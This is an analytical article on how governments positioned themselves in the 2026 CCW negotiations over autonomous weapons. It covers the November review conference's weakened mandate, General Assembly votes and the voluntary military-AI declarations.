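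Some ambiguity is normal in an opening position, and China might have narrowed its own in real negotiations, but it said little in September. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate welcomed the expert report and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate", but did not mention the five traits or the nature of a future instrument.

### Russia and the law that already exists

Russia was much clearer at the same meeting. Its delegate said that international law, including the law of war, applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Russia considers human control important for obeying the law, but thinks each state should choose what form that control takes. The delegate also expected autonomous weapons to make war less harmful.

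The first claim should be taken seriously, because the law of war forbids attacks on civilians whatever the weapon. If a drone that hunts for army lorries hits a bus, investigators need no new treaty to ask whether its commander should have launched it over a road with civilian traffic.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the law of war, has the best answer. It accepts that the law applies but thinks it doesn't adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). In September it objected that the expert report restated general principles without turning them into guidance for the people who develop and use these weapons. In the case of the bus, the law requires the commander to take feasible precautions. But it sets no limit on how often the drone's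 software may confuse buses with lorries or how long the drone may search, and it doesn't specify whether somebody must be able to call the drone back.

In response to the claim that states should choose their own form of control, Austria warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law. One army might require an officer to approve every target, while another might let an officer pick a district and release 20 drones over it. Both governments could truthfully report that they keep human control as they define it, and neither could show that the other had broken a rule.

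Russia's objection to "meaningful human control" is also hard to reconcile with its preference for letting each country decide for itself. If the problem is that international law doesn't clearly define the term, the obvious remedy is to agree on a definition. But Western governments can't easily make this criticism, because the American and British wording is also open to interpretation.

### India's request for more time

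India's ambassador asked the review conference to endorse the September text and then give the experts "sufficient time" to continue deliberating. India did not repeat Russia's claim that the law needs no additions, but it argued against moving to a binding treaty. It said that the technology is changing quickly, that states live in different security conditions, and that rules should not obstruct legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. It also argued that a second set of rules outside the CCW would fragment the law. India wanted the expert group to become a place where governments compare how they apply the agreed elements and the 11 guiding principles that the CCW adopted in 2019.

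India has a stronger security argument than the one its ambassador made. Two of its neighbours, China and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. A government can add autonomy to a drone with new software, and inspectors examining the drone from outside may see no difference. India could therefore comply with a treaty while a neighbour secretly broke it. A treaty could partly address this problem by requiring records of how weapons select targets, if someone reviewed those records.

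The point about changing technology is weaker. It would be a good objection to a treaty that named particular sensors or algorithms, but the September text describes weapons by what they can do, which should go out of date more slowly. Mexico drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the law must change as fast as the technology.

Austria objected most directly to India's proposal, arguing that after ten years of intense discussions, another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the remaining questions. Norway said that in a negotiation, governments could settle these questions while drafting the instrument and call in specialists, as they had for the protocol on explosive remnants of war. Norway's argument is persuasive for technical questions, such as when lawyers must review a weapon again after its software changes. But a negotiating mandate would not remove disagreement about whether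 to accept any binding limit.

### Pakistan's treaty and Iran's two principles

Pakistan was among the first states to call for a ban, in 2013, and in 2023 it submitted its own proposal for a legal instrument to the expert group. At the conference in November 2026 it said the choice before the delegates "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Its case rests largely on the short warning times in South Asia.

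Singapore's objection to a premature binding treaty is the hardest for Pakistan to answer, although Singapore was speaking about treaties in general. It said such a treaty would be less than the "gold standard" that many expect, because it would hardly be effective if the states that build and operate these weapons stayed out. If Pakistan joined and India refused, Pakistan would give up weapons that its rival kept. Pakistan therefore has a good reason to want a treaty negotiated in the CCW, where India takes part, but India can veto it there. Pakistan has not joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, citing its defence needs, which suggests that it knows the risk of giving up weapons alone.

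Iran's position is harder to establish. In its 2025 submission to the UN, Iran preferred binding agreements to voluntary norms and wanted states to make the rules by consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, lists Iran and China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. This second-hand account doesn't distinguish support from willingness. It also repeats the claim that the CCW has made no new law on weapons for 30 years, which leaves out the protocol of 2003.

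Iran wants both a binding protocol and decisions by consensus, but consensus requires every party to agree, and Russia does not agree to a binding protocol. Supporting a protocol also commits Iran to little, because a protocol could not bind it unless it joined the CCW. Iran considers it premature to apply the law of war fully to AI. Russia made the strongest objection to this view, telling the September meeting that the law already applies in full. The experts' report also affirms that the law applies to autonomous weapons.

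### The conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. By then the governments that wanted a treaty had proposed several timetables.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A day later Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, offered a slower plan with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. The plan would have produced a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair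 proposes* (2026).

The United States preferred guidelines and proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Its delegate had argued in September that legal and technical work would need several years, more sessions and specialised subgroups. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty against cluster munitions, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. A treaty on autonomous weapons may take longer than one on cluster munitions, which were a known type of weapon, because autonomy can be part of almost any weapon. But the experts had already spent 30 days of meetings on a draft.

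Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the five-day meeting in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A senior Western diplomat had told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking. The dispute used up meeting time, but a clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week.

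Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last two days, and what happened to it shows how consensus affects a text. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree with him on the outcome.

| Time | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
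| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

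The conference adopted the last version of the mandate shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. It gives the experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They may produce a treaty, but the mandate does not require one.

Russia's resistance was decisive in the final hours. Its delegates reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing them to agree to "negotiations" of any kind, and they also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately wasted time while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible, because both had worked to weaken the text earlier in the week. That is a fair account of the result, since the United States could be constructive at three in the morning only because Russia was blocking an outcome that neither government wanted.

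The change of verb to "elaborate" may matter less than it seems, because a body can elaborate a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention against cybercrime, and it adopted one five years later. The larger losses were "protocol", which would have implied a binding result, and "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have implied some of its content. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, nevertheless told reporters that he expects the process to establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states may regulate, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

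*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Keaten, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might also be seen less favourably. The critics have the stronger case for now. Since September the parties have had an agreed set of elements that leaves its legal status open. They now have two more years to produce an instrument whose legal status is also open, and any one of them can still refuse the result.

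### Votes in New York and signatures at the summits

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes, though not binding, show preferences that consensus decisions hide. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States and Pakistan voted for it, and Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against. China, Iran, Israel and Turkey were among those that abstained.

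On 29 October 2026 the assembly's disarmament committee passed a stronger text, which called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. Three weeks later the CCW's member states could not agree to use the word "negotiations".

India was no longer among the opponents, but it had not necessarily come to favour a treaty. It may have abstained or stayed away, and a government can vote for negotiations on "an instrument" while hoping for a voluntary one. The United States changed its position more clearly, from supporting a request for opinions to opposing a request for negotiations. This change partly reflects the stronger text and partly a new administration.

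A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has produced voluntary declarations. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. India did not, and the Dutch hosts had not invited Russia. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, again including the United States, accepted a more detailed "blueprint", but China declined. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and the United States and China did not.

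The United States argues in Geneva that voluntary guidelines are better than a treaty, but it declined to sign the newest voluntary declaration. China has refused two non-binding texts in a row, though it says it is willing to accept binding rules. It could reply that it prefers rules made at the UN, where it has an equal part in the drafting. In any case, a government's refusal to sign one declaration is weak evidence of what it would do about another.

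### Why the division does not follow NATO

The governments in the Geneva talks do not split neatly into NATO members and their rivals. The table groups some of the main governments by what they said before or during the November conference.

| Position | NATO members | Outside NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a binding protocol | Belgium, Norway | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Pakistan |
| Negotiate, but leave open whether the result binds | Britain, France, Germany | – |
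| Oppose binding rules, or keep discussing | United States, Turkey | Russia, Israel, India |

Some of these groupings are approximate. Norway wanted a binding treaty to be one aim among others. France and Germany joined the 50 states that asked for a strict mandate, but campaigners told Reuters that both would leave its legal force open. Bot Mutiny lists both among the countries that resisted new law. These reports are compatible if the two governments wanted to begin negotiations without committing to an outcome.

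Turkey's position shows most clearly that NATO members disagree. In September it put on record that the experts' work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor form the basis for one. It also stated that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use. Most of that statement is compatible with Russia's position. Belgium, also a NATO member, was asking for a finished draft protocol within a year.

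NATO allies share the voluntary principle of governability, but it does not commit them to accepting the same duties in a treaty, which their enemies could use against them in court.

Military industry explains the division somewhat better. The United States, Russia, Israel and Turkey all build and export armed drones or other advanced weapons, and all resist binding rules. China and Ukraine don't fit this pattern. China has one of the largest drone industries in the world but is reportedly willing to accept a protocol. The Guardian also counts Ukraine as willing, although its army depends on drones that can keep flying after jamming cuts their link to the operator.

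The consensus rule makes such willingness hard to test. A government that expects Russia to refuse can speak in favour of a treaty without changing its own weapons programmes. Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now negotiate it elsewhere. If they do, Russia will no longer be able to block the text, and China, Pakistan and Iran will have to decide whether to sign it.
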